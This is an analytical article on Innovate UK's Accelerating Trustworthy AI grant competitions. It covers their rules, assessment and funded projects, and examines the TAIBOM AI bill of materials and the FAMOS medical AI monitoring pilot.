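# Innovate UK's "Accelerating Trustworthy AI" grant competitions, 2022 to 2024

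## Origins of the scheme and the Phase 1 feasibility studies, December 2022 to July 2023

Accelerating Trustworthy AI was a two-phase British grant competition for firms developing artificial intelligence (AI) products that people have good reason to trust. Innovate UK, the public agency that gives innovation grants to businesses, opened it in December 2022 and planned to spend up to £21 million. According to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, Phase 1 funded 42 short feasibility studies in 2023, and Phase 2 then funded 21 larger development projects.

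### The institutions behind it

Innovate UK is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most of the government's money for research and innovation. The grants came from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, which helps turn technologies that the government regards as critical into commercial products. The fund began with £250 million for AI, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and UKRI lists a further £70 million for telecommunications. Since February 2023 UKRI has answered to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is also responsible for AI policy. DSIT did not exist when the competition opened, and Innovate UK's online briefing, *Accelerating Trustworthy AI*, made both phases conditional on approval from the Treasury and the former Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy.

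Official documents now list the competition under BridgeAI, Innovate UK's £100 million programme to spread the use of AI among British businesses, but the competition came first. It opened on 12 December 2022. BridgeAI launched publicly at an event in London on 26 April 2023, three months after the Phase 1 deadline. The launch announcement, the Hartree Centre's *Innovate UK Launches £100 Million AI Fund for UK Business*, presents a different competition as the programme's upcoming one and does not mention trustworthy AI. The feasibility studies became BridgeAI's first funding round only later, and *Bridging the AI divide* (2024), Innovate UK's first annual report on the programme, lists them as such.

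The trustworthy AI competition did not fit closely with BridgeAI, which concentrates on four sectors where few firms use AI: agriculture and food processing, construction, the creative industries, and transport and warehousing. The competition had no target sectors, and its rules excluded primary production in agriculture. BridgeAI could supplement the grants with help in kind from its delivery partners. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, offers firms technical experts and supercomputer time. Digital Catapult promotes advanced digital technology in industry, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. The fourth partner, the national standards body BSI, advises on standards for responsible AI, as its sector lead Matilda Rhode explained in Innovate UK's *BridgeAI one year on* (2024).

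By the end of 2025 the programme had allocated £74.6 million to 417 projects through eleven competitions, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). If the two phases of Accelerating Trustworthy AI cost what Innovate UK planned, they make up more than a quarter of that sum. The competition is easy to confuse with another from the same programme, which in August 2024 gave 98 projects a share of £32 million to raise productivity, according to the UK government's *AI to reduce train delays, speed up NHS prescriptions*.

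AI assurance means measuring, testing and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Examples include auditing a recruitment model for bias against women, certifying a medical imaging product, and monitoring a model after its release for a fall in accuracy. The government already had a roadmap for building a market in such services. A firm that makes an ordinary AI product, such as a scheduling tool, and ensures that it is fair and explainable has produced trustworthy AI but is not selling assurance. Innovate UK's competition was open to both kinds of firm, and its documents do not fully distinguish between them.

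### The case Innovate UK made

Innovate UK briefed applicants online on 14 December 2022, two days after opening the competition. The slides, Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* (2022), begin by comparing the UK with other countries. The UK ranked third in the world in an AI index but eleventh in AI adoption, while Germany, France, China and the United States were investing sums between £1.4 billion and £5.4 billion. To address the weak adoption, Innovate UK wanted firms to consider trustworthiness, which it said would "boost adoption and long term success".

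The slides give no source for either ranking. Third place matches the UK's position in the Global AI Index, published by the news company Tortoise Media. The UK held that position from 2019 until it fell to fourth in 2023, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, describes "number 3 in the world on AI" as a frequent claim by the British government.

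The eleventh-place ranking is shakier. It probably comes from the Global AI Adoption Index, a survey commissioned by IBM (2022), in which 26% of British respondents said that their company had deployed AI. That put the UK eleventh among the 14 markets surveyed (13 countries, plus Latin America as a block), not eleventh in the world. The United States, a leader in AI, came twelfth with 25%, so the UK's place is hard to read as evidence of a peculiarly British failure to use AI. In the 2023 edition, 37% of large UK firms used AI, compared with 33% in the United States, 32% in Germany and 26% in France, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2025). Those figures cover only firms with more than 1,000 employees, whereas the 2022 sample included small ones, so they do not prove that British adoption rose. They do suggest that the UK's rank depends a good deal on which firms are surveyed.

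Innovate UK took its figures on trustworthy practice almost word for word from a press release by IBM (2022) about the same 2022 survey. Of the British companies, 71% said that being able to explain how their AI reached its decisions mattered to their business. Yet 71% had taken no steps to reduce bias, 72% were not tracking model drift (the change in a model's performance as real-world conditions come to differ from its training data), and 64% had not made sure that they could explain the decisions. Most of the companies (82%) believed that consumers would rather buy from a company with a transparent and ethical approach to AI.

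Morning Consult, a polling firm, put the questions online in April 2022 to 500 people in the UK with a say in their company's IT decisions. The 82% figure therefore shows what IT managers think consumers want. IBM sells AI products, so it had an interest in the answers. Still, there was a large gap between what firms valued and what they did, and firms outside the UK showed a similar one. Worldwide, IBM found that 74% had not taken steps to reduce bias, 68% were not tracking model drift and 61% could not vouch for explanations of AI decisions.

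The survey does not, however, support the claim that distrust slows adoption. British firms named a shortage of skills as the main obstacle to using AI, with 38% citing it. Worldwide, the five leading obstacles were a lack of skills, high prices, a lack of tools for building models, difficulty integrating projects, and complex data. A lack of trust was not among them. Distrust may slow adoption in ways that IT managers do not report, but skills were the main obstacle in Innovate UK's own evidence.

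The briefing also had the nearest thing to a definition that the competition offered. Innovate UK divided trustworthiness into four parts:

- Fairness covered accessibility, bias, and the participation of stakeholders.
- Robustness and safety meant systems that are secure against cyberattack by design, work reliably and keep unintended harm to a minimum.
- Transparency took in explainability, traceability and, a little oddly, data privacy, which can pull in the opposite direction.
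- Human oversight meant keeping a person in the loop and using AI to support human decisions.

The competition's formal rules included none of this. They use the phrase "trusted and responsible" AI throughout without defining either word, and applicants were not asked to address the four parts. The range of eligible technology was just as wide. The slides, from two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, list fifteen techniques, from computer vision to "artificial general intelligence", with generative AI as one of them.

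### The rules of Phase 1

Innovate UK set aside £2 million for Phase 1, according to its official rules, *Accelerating trustworthy AI*. Only a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) or a research and technology organisation (RTO), which does applied research for industry, could lead a study. Each applied alone and could submit up to two applications. A grant had to be between £25,000 and £50,000 and could cover all eligible costs. Applicants had about six weeks, including Christmas, to submit proposals by 25 January 2023. The studies could last up to three months, starting by 1 May and ending by 31 July.

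The date for notifying winners was less certain, since the rules give 10 March but the slides give 3 April. A firm notified on 3 April would have had four weeks before the latest permitted start to complete the eight steps of project set-up, which included finance checks and a signed grant offer letter.

Every applicant had to show how the product would contribute to trusted and responsible AI, how it would speed up the development or deployment of AI, that at least one use of it would benefit SMEs, and how the firm would get the data it needed. The project also had to address at least one of four themes: data pre-processing (cleaning and preparing data), modelling, evaluation and deployment. These are roughly the stages any machine learning product goes through, so the themes probably excluded few projects, if any.

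Besides testing whether an idea could work, as feasibility studies normally do, these studies had to assemble the partners for Phase 2. The consortium had to include at least two SMEs that would use the product, one research organisation and one large organisation, and Innovate UK encouraged applicants to add an RTO. Including the lead firm, that made at least five members, unless the lead filled one of those places itself. By the end of the study, the lead firm had to confirm the partners' commitment and produce a technical report on what they would build. Up to 40% of the project's costs could go on workshops, meetings, travel and subcontractors to find partners, so a firm with the maximum £50,000 could spend £20,000 on this and have £30,000 left for the technical work.

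The Phase 1 funding was small for either job. Phase 2 offered £19 million for year-long projects costing between £700,000 and £1.2 million each. Only consortia from Phase 1 could compete for it.

Applicants could use subcontractors from anywhere in the UK. To use a foreign one, they had to name the British contractors they had approached and explain why those contractors could not do the work, and Innovate UK would not accept a lower price as a sufficient reason. The work had to take place in the UK, and the firm had to intend to exploit the results in or from the UK. Innovate UK ruled out dealings with Russian or Belarusian entities, primary production in farming, fishery and aquaculture, the purchase of road freight transport, and grants conditional on exports or on the use of British inputs. It also rejected resubmitted applications and, according to the slides, firms that had made no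 substantial effort to exploit an earlier award.

Applicants also faced a limit on past subsidies, because Innovate UK gave the money as "minimal financial assistance", a category of small subsidy exempt from the usual controls. *Part 3 Exemptions* of the Subsidy Control Act 2022 caps such aid at £315,000 per enterprise over the current financial year to date and the two before it. Lancaster City Council's *Minimal Financial Assistance Declaration* gives 4 January 2023, in the middle of the application window, as the date the provision came into force.

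A firm that had already received £280,000 of this kind of aid within the period could request up to £35,000, which would bring it to the £315,000 limit. A larger request would make it ineligible. A firm that had received more than £290,000 could not take part, because the smallest grant was £25,000. The limit counted only minimal assistance and its close equivalents. A company could have received a far larger research grant on another legal basis and still have had its full allowance, so the rule did little to direct money towards firms new to public funding.

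### What the assessors scored

Only applicants selected through the Phase 1 assessment could compete for the £19 million in Phase 2. The application form had twelve questions, with a 400-word limit on each answer. Assessors scored all but the first two, which covered the applicant's location and past subsidies.

| Scored question | What the applicant had to explain |
|---|---|
| 3. Need or challenge | The business need or market opportunity, and the limits of existing products |
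| 4. Approach and innovation | The contribution to trusted and responsible AI, and seven further points, including the advance on existing products, freedom to operate and competitiveness |
| 5. Team and resources | Roles, skills, equipment and outside parties |
| 6. Market awareness | The size, structure and growth of the target markets |
| 7. Outcomes and route to market | Customers, profit, productivity and protection of the results |
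| 8. Wider impacts | Economic benefits to others, and environmental, regional and social effects |
| 9. Project management | Work packages, their costs, reporting lines and a plan |
| 10. Risks | Technical, commercial, managerial and environmental risks, and any regulatory or ethical issues |
| 11. Added value | What public money would change |
| 12. Costs and value for money | The cost, the grant, and the value to the firm and the taxpayer |

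Trustworthiness appears by name once, as the first of eight points under question 4. The rules give no weights, but if every question counted equally, and every point within question 4 did too, the contribution to trusted AI would have been worth a little over 1% of the marks. Question 8 mentions the related matters of social inclusion and health and safety, and question 10 asks how the applicant would handle certification and ethical issues as risks to the project. No question asks how the applicant would demonstrate that its product was trustworthy, whether by a metric, a published standard or an independent test.

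Innovate UK arguably considered trustworthiness before the assessors scored applications. Applicants had to explain in a separate statement of up to 400 words how their project fitted the scope of the competition, and Innovate UK did not send out-of-scope projects to the assessors. The rules also barred funding for any project that did not "clearly demonstrate" a contribution to trusted and responsible AI. In a proposal for a bias-testing tool, for example, the answers on need and innovation would be about trust however the questions were worded.

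This seems right, but a condition of entry can only admit or reject proposals, not rank them. Suppose one proposal offered a rigorous new test for bias but was vague about who would buy it, while another added a modest explanation feature to a product with a well-researched market. If both met the condition, the second would very likely score higher on this form. Innovate UK's "portfolio approach" let it pass over a high-scoring project to get a spread of technologies and markets, but that spread had nothing to do with the quality of the assurance either.

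The scheme therefore selected for small firms with a credible commercial plan and a product in which trust played some part. That was reasonable for a business agency running a competition whose stated aim was adoption, but it makes winning a grant weak evidence that a firm had a good method for making AI trustworthy. This selection also helps explain why the later winners included an explainable "creative copilot" for interior designers alongside companies that monitor medical AI.

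### The result in June 2023

The government announced the Phase 1 awards on 14 June 2023, during London Tech Week. Under the competition's timetable, the feasibility studies should have been about half over by then. The awards were the smallest item in a £54 million package, most of which went to universities: £31 million for a research consortium under the University of Southampton, £13 million for projects on net zero and £8 million for two research fellowships. The government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* mentions the feasibility studies only in the notes to editors.

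Forty-two studies shared the £2 million, according to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. The average was about £47,600, so most winners must have asked for close to the £50,000 maximum. Innovate UK's first annual report on BridgeAI and Innovate UK's anniversary article of July 2024 give the number of studies as 43, with no explanation for the difference. That would lower the average to about £46,500.

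UKRI described the winners' work as a range of tools to help people assess AI technologies for governance, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, interpretability, and privacy and security. This description covers assurance tools, while the competition rules would have allowed any AI product that contributed to trust. It also adds governance and accountability to the description applicants heard in December, and omits human oversight.

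## Phase 2: rules, selection and the 21 funded projects, August 2023 to February 2024

In Phase 2 the consortia formed during the feasibility studies competed for the money to turn their plans into products.

### The rules as planned

The plan for Phase 2 dates from December 2022, before Phase 1 had begun. Innovate UK promised in the Phase 1 rules to invite the consortium behind each successful study to apply for Phase 2, and said at the applicant briefing that the expected result was an "innovative product or solution".

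At that point Innovate UK still called the second phase "potential", and it later departed from parts of the plan. At least two of the projects it funded had 15 months instead of 12, and at least one had a budget of about £1.5 million, above the planned maximum of £1.2 million.

The terms also became harder for small firms. The recorded Phase 2 grants to the lead firms cover 70% of their costs, whereas Phase 1 grants covered the full amount, so a firm had to find the other 30% itself. Innovate UK offered one lead firm £740,263 and another £563,388. Both amounts exceed the £315,000 limit on small subsidies that governed Phase 1, so Innovate UK must have made these awards on a different legal basis.

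### Assessment and announcement

Innovate UK called for assessors between 19 and 27 September 2023, under competition number 1684, and scheduled the assessment for 9 to 23 October. A consortium that finished its feasibility study on 31 July, the last permitted day, therefore had at most ten weeks to write a proposal for a project about twenty times as large.

The first projects began on 1 January 2024. A list of Innovate UK grants to London organisations on the business news site BusinessCloud gives that start date for two of them, led by All Street Research and RAIQC. Both had an end date of 31 March 2025. Others started later and kept to the planned length of one year. The University of Leeds' *Explainable AI (XAI)* gives 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2025 for Visualist's project, and *Addressing Hallucinations in Generative AI for Customer Service Applications* (Perez-Beltrachini, 2025)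 gives February 2024 to February 2025 for Algomo's.

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the awards on 6 February 2024, the day the government published its response to the consultation on AI regulation. By then, at least two projects had been running for five weeks. UKRI described the £19 million as part of a £100 million boost to AI research and said the money would support "over 116" businesses and research organisations in 21 projects.

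The sum is what Innovate UK had budgeted fourteen months earlier, and averages about £905,000 a project, 19 times the average Phase 1 grant. UKRI did not say how many consortia had applied. The 42 feasibility studies could have led to at most 42 proposals, so at least half of the applicants must have won (or just under half, if there were 43 studies). Firms already in Phase 1 therefore had good odds, and much of the selection had happened in early 2023, through an application form whose questions were mostly commercial.

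The 21 projects had an average of five or six organisations each, about what the consortium rule required. The total of 116 organisations probably includes every participant, including some that received no money. Several large partners, including Barclays and BAE Systems, have no recorded grant.

### The winners

UKRI's announcement gives the lead firm and title of every project but no amounts. The project types in the table below are not Innovate UK's. "Checking" means customers would use the tool to test, document or monitor AI systems, usually ones somebody else had built. "Product" means the firm was developing its own AI product and making it more trustworthy.

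| Lead firm | What the project proposed | Field | Type | Grant (selected projects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aival | Software for hospital staff to test commercial radiology AI on their own site | Health | Checking | |
| RAIQC | Tools to evaluate medical imaging AI before it goes on sale and to watch it afterwards | Health | Checking | |
| Newton's Tree | A service that monitors AI across separate sites | Health | Checking | |
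| Holistic AI | A platform for managing AI risks, for use in creating insurance products | Insurance | Checking | |
| Glideology | A framework for assessing AI on building projects | Construction | Checking | |
| NquiringMinds | An inventory of an AI system's components, with verifiable claims about them | General | Checking | £1,122,161 |
| Etiq AI | Software for testing AI | General | Checking | |
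| Stratiphy | A machine learning platform for asset and credit managers | Finance | Product | About £1 million |
| All Street Research | "AI-as-a-Service" | Finance and retail | Product | £643,959 (London partners only) |
| Algomo | Customer service chatbots that invent fewer answers | Customer service | Product | |
| Advanced Infrastructure Technology | Machine learning on energy consumption data | Energy | Product | |
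| Direk | Automatic recommendations for saving energy | Energy | Product | |
| Block Dox | AI for managing critical buildings | Buildings | Product | |
| Robok | AI for safer and more efficient logistics | Transport and logistics | Product | |
| Visualist Technologies | A digital assistant for interior designers | Creative industries | Product | £731,927 (grant or full cost) |
| Habitat Learn | Captions and notes for lectures | Education | Product | |
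| AI for Global Goals | Personalised training with generative AI | Training | Product | |
| Eolas Insight | AI-generated maps | Mapping | Product | |
| The Data Analysis Bureau | Estimates of safety risks, using data from separate sources | Safety | Product | |
| Wyser | Research into bias in speech recognition | Speech technology | Unclear | |
| Thema AI | The title is only the firm's name | Unclear | Unclear | |

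On this count, seven projects were tools for checking AI, twelve were AI products, and two are hard to place. Most could be classified by title, but a few needed other evidence. Etiq's title, "A software solution for trustworthy AI", is too vague to classify, but the firm sells software that recommends tests for AI code, according to BusinessCloud, so its project is counted as a checking tool. Glideology's title mentions only trustworthy AI for construction, but Constructing Excellence's *Trusted and Responsible Data and Artificial Intelligence in Construction* describes the project as a structured way to assess the trustworthiness and risk of AI on building projects. The contractors BAM and Skanska were partners in the project.

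The title of Habitat Learn's project, "DeepMyna phase two", does not show what the project was about, so the table entry is based on a case study by Innovate UK Business Connect (2026), the agency's networking arm. The case study describes the firm's BridgeAI work as research into bias and classroom acoustics for a transcription service.

Algomo's project is the hardest to classify. It dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, and a good hallucination detector could be a standalone checking tool. But according to the University of Essex's *Tackling hallucinations in generative AI* (2025), the job of the project's research assistant, Nikil Patel, included building the detection methods into Algomo's own product, so it counts as a chatbot with a trust feature.

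Block Dox is also a mixed case. Sunway University's *TRUST2* describes the project as building-management AI that can explain its decisions, which is clearly a product. ISPE's *Trustworthy AI for smart building management in modular buildings* describes a pilot, very likely from the same project, in which the consultancy d-fine assesses the system that Block Dox and University College London are building. The consortium included an assurance provider but meant to sell building management.

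Wyser's research could lead to either type. A study of bias in speech recognition might become a test that any developer could run, or improve only the firm's own software.

A good checking tool can improve products from many firms, while a trust feature improves a single product. If the seven checking projects received average grants, they got about £6.3 million, a third of the money. UKRI described the Phase 1 winners' work as tools for assessing AI, but that description does not fit most of the projects that went on to Phase 2.

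All three health projects are tools for checking AI, and no other field has more than one such tool. This may be because hospitals buy medical AI from outside suppliers and are responsible for what happens to patients, so they have a use for independent tests. Every winner in energy and education was building a product instead.

### Few winners in BridgeAI's target sectors

Only three winners clearly fall within BridgeAI's four target sectors: Glideology in construction, Robok in logistics and Visualist in the creative industries. Block Dox is a fourth if managing a finished building counts as construction. None of the 21 titles mentions farming or food, although food processing projects were eligible.

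Three projects were in health and three were in finance and insurance, not counting Algomo's, which used banking data. Two were in energy and two were in education and training.

The rules allowed this spread, but Innovate UK directed other BridgeAI money at the four sectors. Its *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*, for example, offered up to £2 million for AI that would build skills in them. If projects in those sectors received average grants, they got only £2.7 million to £3.6 million of the £19 million for trustworthy AI. BridgeAI's total is therefore more than its target sectors received.

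### How one consortium divided its grant

Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of grants, shows how the money could be split within a project. NquiringMinds led the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), which adapts a method for listing the parts of software so that it works for AI. The figures below come from UKRI's *TAIBOM*. The database holds the record twice with identical figures, so anyone adding up grants should count it only once.

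| Partner | Project cost | Grant offer | Share of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NquiringMinds (lead) | £1,057,520 | £740,263 | 70% |
| Copper Horse | £222,173 | £155,521 | 70% |
| TechWorksHub | £159,080 | £159,080 | 100% |
| University of Oxford | £67,297 | £67,297 | 100% |
| BSI Standards | No figure | No figure | |
| BAE Systems Surface Ships | No figure | No figure | |
| Total recorded | £1,506,070 | £1,122,161 | 75% |

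Project cost is the full eligible cost of a partner's work, and the grant offer is the part that Innovate UK agreed to pay. The two companies whose grants covered 70% of their costs had to pay the remaining £383,909, most of it owed by NquiringMinds. The grants covered all the costs of the university and TechWorksHub, an industry association.

All Street's project followed a similar scale. In BusinessCloud's list, All Street and the financial news company Proactive Investors were each offered 70% of their costs, while two large retailers, Marks and Spencer and Watches of Switzerland, were offered 50%. Barclays also took part, but no figure is recorded for it.

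In both projects, the lead firm received most of the money. NquiringMinds received 66% of the TAIBOM grant, and All Street received 87% of the money that went to its project's London partners. Marks and Spencer and Watches of Switzerland each received less than £25,000. Great Ormond Street Hospital received £8,082 in RAIQC's project.

These small shares fit the partners' roles. In Algomo's consortium, according to Perez-Beltrachini, the large company supplied banking data, piloted the product and gave access to customers, while Algomo provided the chatbot platform. The large company was presumably NatWest, which the University of Essex names as a partner. Visualist's two commercial partners, Sanderson Design Group and Fourteen AM, were to test its assistant. A typical Phase 2 grant paid mainly for a small firm to develop its own product, with some academic help and a few potential customers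 to try it out.

All these amounts are offers. Innovate UK notes on its funded-projects data page that every award depends on "grant offer and conditions being met", so the totals may differ from what it eventually paid.

### Whether £1.2 million was a limit on costs

TAIBOM's recorded costs are about £300,000 above the maximum that Innovate UK had announced in 2022. The most likely explanation is that the range of £700,000 to £1.2 million ended up applying to the grant rather than to total costs. In Phase 1 a grant could cover the whole cost, so the difference hardly mattered and it would have been easy to use one word for both. *Habitat Learn awarded Innovate UK grant*, a notice from SETsquared, a business incubator that supports Habitat Learn, also gives the Phase 2 maximum as £1.2 million of grant funding. TAIBOM's grant of £1.12 million is within that limit.

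The size of the fund also suggests that some projects cost more than £1.2 million. If none had, the 21 together would have cost at most £25.2 million, and Innovate UK would have had to cover at least 75% of their costs to award £19 million. It covered just under 75% of TAIBOM's costs and 68% of the costs of All Street's London partners.

Stratiphy's award is also hard to fit under a £1.2 million limit on costs. Stratiphy, three other financial companies and the universities of Bristol and Birmingham together won a £1 million grant, BusinessCloud reported. If the universities received 100% of their costs and the companies 70%, as in TAIBOM, the universities would have had to account for more than two-fifths of the project's costs to keep the total within £1.2 million. Yet Bristol's part of the grant pays for one postdoctoral researcher for 12 months, according to the University of Bristol's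 *Funding award* (2024), so Birmingham would have needed a far larger share for the two universities to reach that proportion.

Innovate UK may instead have kept a limit on costs but raised it before Phase 2 opened. The known grants fit that explanation too.

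## What the projects built and what is known of the results, 2024 to 2026

TAIBOM, the AI bill of materials project led by NquiringMinds, is the best documented of the 21 projects. NquiringMinds sells secure data-sharing and analytics systems.

### From T-CHAIN to TAIBOM

NquiringMinds began with a £49,722 Phase 1 study called T-CHAIN. UKRI's project summary, *T-CHAIN*, lists seven things a user has to trust before trusting an AI system: the algorithm's design, the code that implements it, the training data, the validation data, the data in each query, the machines that train the system and the machines that run it.

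T-CHAIN would let anyone who knew about one of these parts, such as a data supplier or an outside auditor, sign a digital statement about it. Users could combine the statements into a picture of the whole system. The signatures would follow Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for claims that a reader can check cryptographically. NquiringMinds treated trust as relative, so two organisations with different security needs could read the same statements and reasonably reach different verdicts.

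Phase 2 addressed a more basic problem. A signed claim that a model is fair is of little use if nobody can tell whether it refers to the model now running. According to UKRI, the project therefore aimed to give AI systems and their parts stable labels and to create a common way of attaching claims to them. It planned commercial tools and international standards. TechWorks' *SBOM and TAIBOM* (2025) summarises a talk at Oxford in which Nick Allott, the chief executive of NquiringMinds, argued that without proper labels and versions, most other talk of trustworthy AI becomes "relatively meaningless".

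### How TAIBOM works

TAIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, a company with SBOMs can look up which of its products contain it. AI systems also have components that SBOMs do not cover well, mainly the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). These often come from different organisations.

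The design, as Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) describe it in *TAIBOM*, comes down to four steps:

1. The developer makes an inventory, with a record for each dataset, piece of code, configuration file and set of weights. A dataset's record gives its location and licence. A code record includes an SBOM and any known vulnerabilities.
2. Software calculates a cryptographic hash of each part. This is a short string that works as a fingerprint: the same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. Whoever is responsible for the part then signs the record with a private key, so others can check who signed it and that nobody has edited it since.
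3. Further signed records link the parts. The weights point back to the training data and training code, and the deployed system points back to the weights, the configuration and the code that runs them.
4. Anyone with access to a part can recalculate its hash and compare it with the signed one. If the two differ, the check fails, and the links show what else depends on that part.

TAIBOM needs no central database. Each organisation can keep its own records, and a buyer can follow the links between the records to check, for example, whether the developer has retrained a model since it was certified.

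Suppose a supplier signs a file of labels for 10,000 chest X-rays, and the file's hash begins 7f3a. Somebody later changes 50 labels from "abnormal" to "normal", which changes the hash to one that begins c21e. A developer who checks the file before training will see the mismatch and can refuse to use it. If the labels were changed after training, the model's weights are unaffected, but anybody who checks the file before using it to retrain or audit the model will still see the mismatch.

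A dishonest or careless developer is harder to catch. The developer could train on the altered file and then sign a record linking the new weights to the original file. All the hashes would match, because a hash of the weights contains no information about which data produced them. The signature identifies who made the claim but does not prove it, so an auditor might have to repeat the training to check.

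If the 50 labels were already wrong when the supplier signed the file, every later check would still pass, because the software calculates the hash from whatever the file contains. A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since signing. Somebody who had inspected the labels could add a signed statement about their quality, but the buyer would then be relying on that inspection.

TAIBOM would still help once somebody discovered the error, since the links would identify the models trained on the file. But it doesn't yet have a procedure for withdrawing the signatures on a part that turns out to be bad, which Safronov and colleagues leave to future work.

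### The comparison with existing tools

Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX across four uses. Developers use model cards to describe a model's training, intended uses and limits. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for SBOMs, and both now have extensions for AI.

| Use | TAIBOM | Model cards | SPDX and CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring training data | Signed and versioned records with hashes | Description only | Can refer to datasets, without formal signing |
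| Detecting poisoned training data | Hash checks detect tampering | No support | No tamper detection for datasets |
| Detecting changes to the deployed system | Checks on code, weights and configuration | No checks after training | A fixed list of dependencies |
| Tracing a new software vulnerability | Traces it to the models affected | No link to vulnerabilities | Traces it to software packages only |

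TAIBOM comes out ahead in every row of the table, but its designers drew up the table and compared features on paper. They did not attack a real system, measure how often each tool caught a change, or time the checks.

The row on poisoned data seems to overstate TAIBOM's advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, the designers acknowledge that SPDX and CycloneDX can both store file hashes, and a hash stored in either format will expose an altered dataset. Hash checks also can't detect poison that was in the data before the hash was made. TAIBOM adds a signed chain from data to weights to deployed system, which is more useful for tracing a problem than for detecting it.

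Another difficulty is that some training datasets run to petabytes, so the designers suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data. This weakens the guarantee considerably. If a signer hashed a random 1% of the blocks in a dataset, a change confined to one block would have a 99% chance of going undetected. The 50 altered labels in the example, spread over 50 blocks, would all go undetected about 60% of the time.

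The designers acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure. Their guarantees hold only if the data providers, the signers and the signing infrastructure are trustworthy.

There is less evidence about whether TAIBOM is used. The project's code is public. An undated consortium announcement in Electronic Specifier, *TechWorks AI joins forces on initiative to lead the future*, describes TAIBOM as "rapidly emerging as a leading standard", but also invites organisations to review it, test it and suggest uses, which sounds more like a draft. BAE Systems was a partner when the IoT Security Foundation announced the project's launch, but is not on the later list of backers. In June 2026 a footnote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* listed TAIBOM beside SPDX, CycloneDX and work by the G7. Specialists outside the consortium evidently know of it, but the footnote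 does not show that anyone has adopted it.

### Newton's Tree and the monitoring of medical AI

TAIBOM can show that a model has not changed, but its performance can still drift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Newton's Tree, which sells hospitals a platform for choosing and monitoring AI products, works on this problem. UKRI lists the company's Phase 2 project as "Federated AI monitoring service", the full name of its product FAMOS.

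The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) chose FAMOS as one of four case studies for the pilot of its AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to find gaps in the rules for medical AI. Both the Airlock and the grant therefore contributed to the results.

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, the FAMOS dashboard tracks the quality of the images going into an AI product, the product's outputs over time, and how often staff agree with those outputs. It tracks agreement because hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, and clinicians can slip into accepting its answers without thinking, which is known as automation bias. Hospitals can examine their own data in detail, while manufacturers and regulators see only anonymised trends.

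Newton's Tree tested the dashboard at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, on chest X-ray products from Qure.ai and Annalise. It planned for nearly 3,000 patients across the two sites and recruited four readers at each. The published findings come from an interim analysis.

The technical part worked. Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, reports in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* that measurements appeared within 20 seconds of the AI's output at Leeds. The dashboard also showed that images from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, and fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals.

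Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more and more as the study went on, while agreement at Leeds stayed fairly stable. The MHRA reports a statistically significant difference between the sites and suggests that automation bias may explain it. But the two groups also differed in experience and working hours. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience each, plus one trainee, and they worked from nine to five. Glasgow had four trainees, who read at irregular hours, including at night. With only four readers at each site, one person could also have produced the trend.

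Rising agreement with the AI is ambiguous in any case. If agreement rises from 80% to 90% and the AI is right 95% of the time, the readers may be making fewer mistakes. If the AI is right only 80% of the time, they must be accepting wrong answers in at least 10% of cases. FAMOS would display the same trend for both, because it does not compare the answers with the correct diagnosis. To establish over-reliance, the researchers would need to count how often the readers agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

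The finding has been restated more firmly than the data support. The MHRA's case study says the trend "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias", which is as far as the data go. Later, the same report says the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance", and Shuaib's article says one site "showed higher automation bias".

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) records other limits identified at a workshop in March 2025. FAMOS can flag a hazardous situation but cannot determine whether an error has occurred. It does not use demographic data, so it could miss a decline that affects only one group of patients. There is also no agreed threshold for acting on a change. Participants offered a 5% deviation as an example, and suggested a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention.

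Despite these gaps, the project had some effect on the regulator. *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (MHRA, 2025) says the agency's work with Newton's Tree showed that continuous monitoring matters, and it recommends guidance on the subject. Newton's Tree also sells FAMOS as part of its wider platform, according to the product's entry in the government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*.

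### Holistic AI's platform for insurers

Holistic AI has finished its Phase 2 project, worth about £1.12 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Building trust in AI* (2026). Its platform searches an insurance company's systems for AI, including tools that staff have adopted without telling anybody. It assesses each tool it finds for fairness, reliability, transparency and privacy, and gives it a risk score. It then monitors the tools for changes and produces reports for managers and regulators.

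The case study reports that the project has moved from a feasibility study to "platform development and validation", but it gives no test results and names no insurer that uses the product. Commercial launch across the sector is planned but has not yet happened.

The missing evidence matters most for the risk score. UKRI's title for the project described a platform for "insurance product creation". Insurers selling cover against AI failures need to estimate how much they are likely to pay out, and a score can rank systems sensibly but still be useless for setting a premium. Holistic AI could test its scores by checking whether the systems it rated as risky later caused more incidents or larger losses. The case study focuses more on helping insurers govern the AI they use themselves, for which a rough ranking may be good enough.

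### Evidence on the scheme as a whole

BridgeAI's annual reports add little about the results of this competition. The 2026 edition of Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* contains 21 case studies, and none is about any of the 21 lead firms. Most describe firms that received advice, training, vouchers or places on an accelerator.

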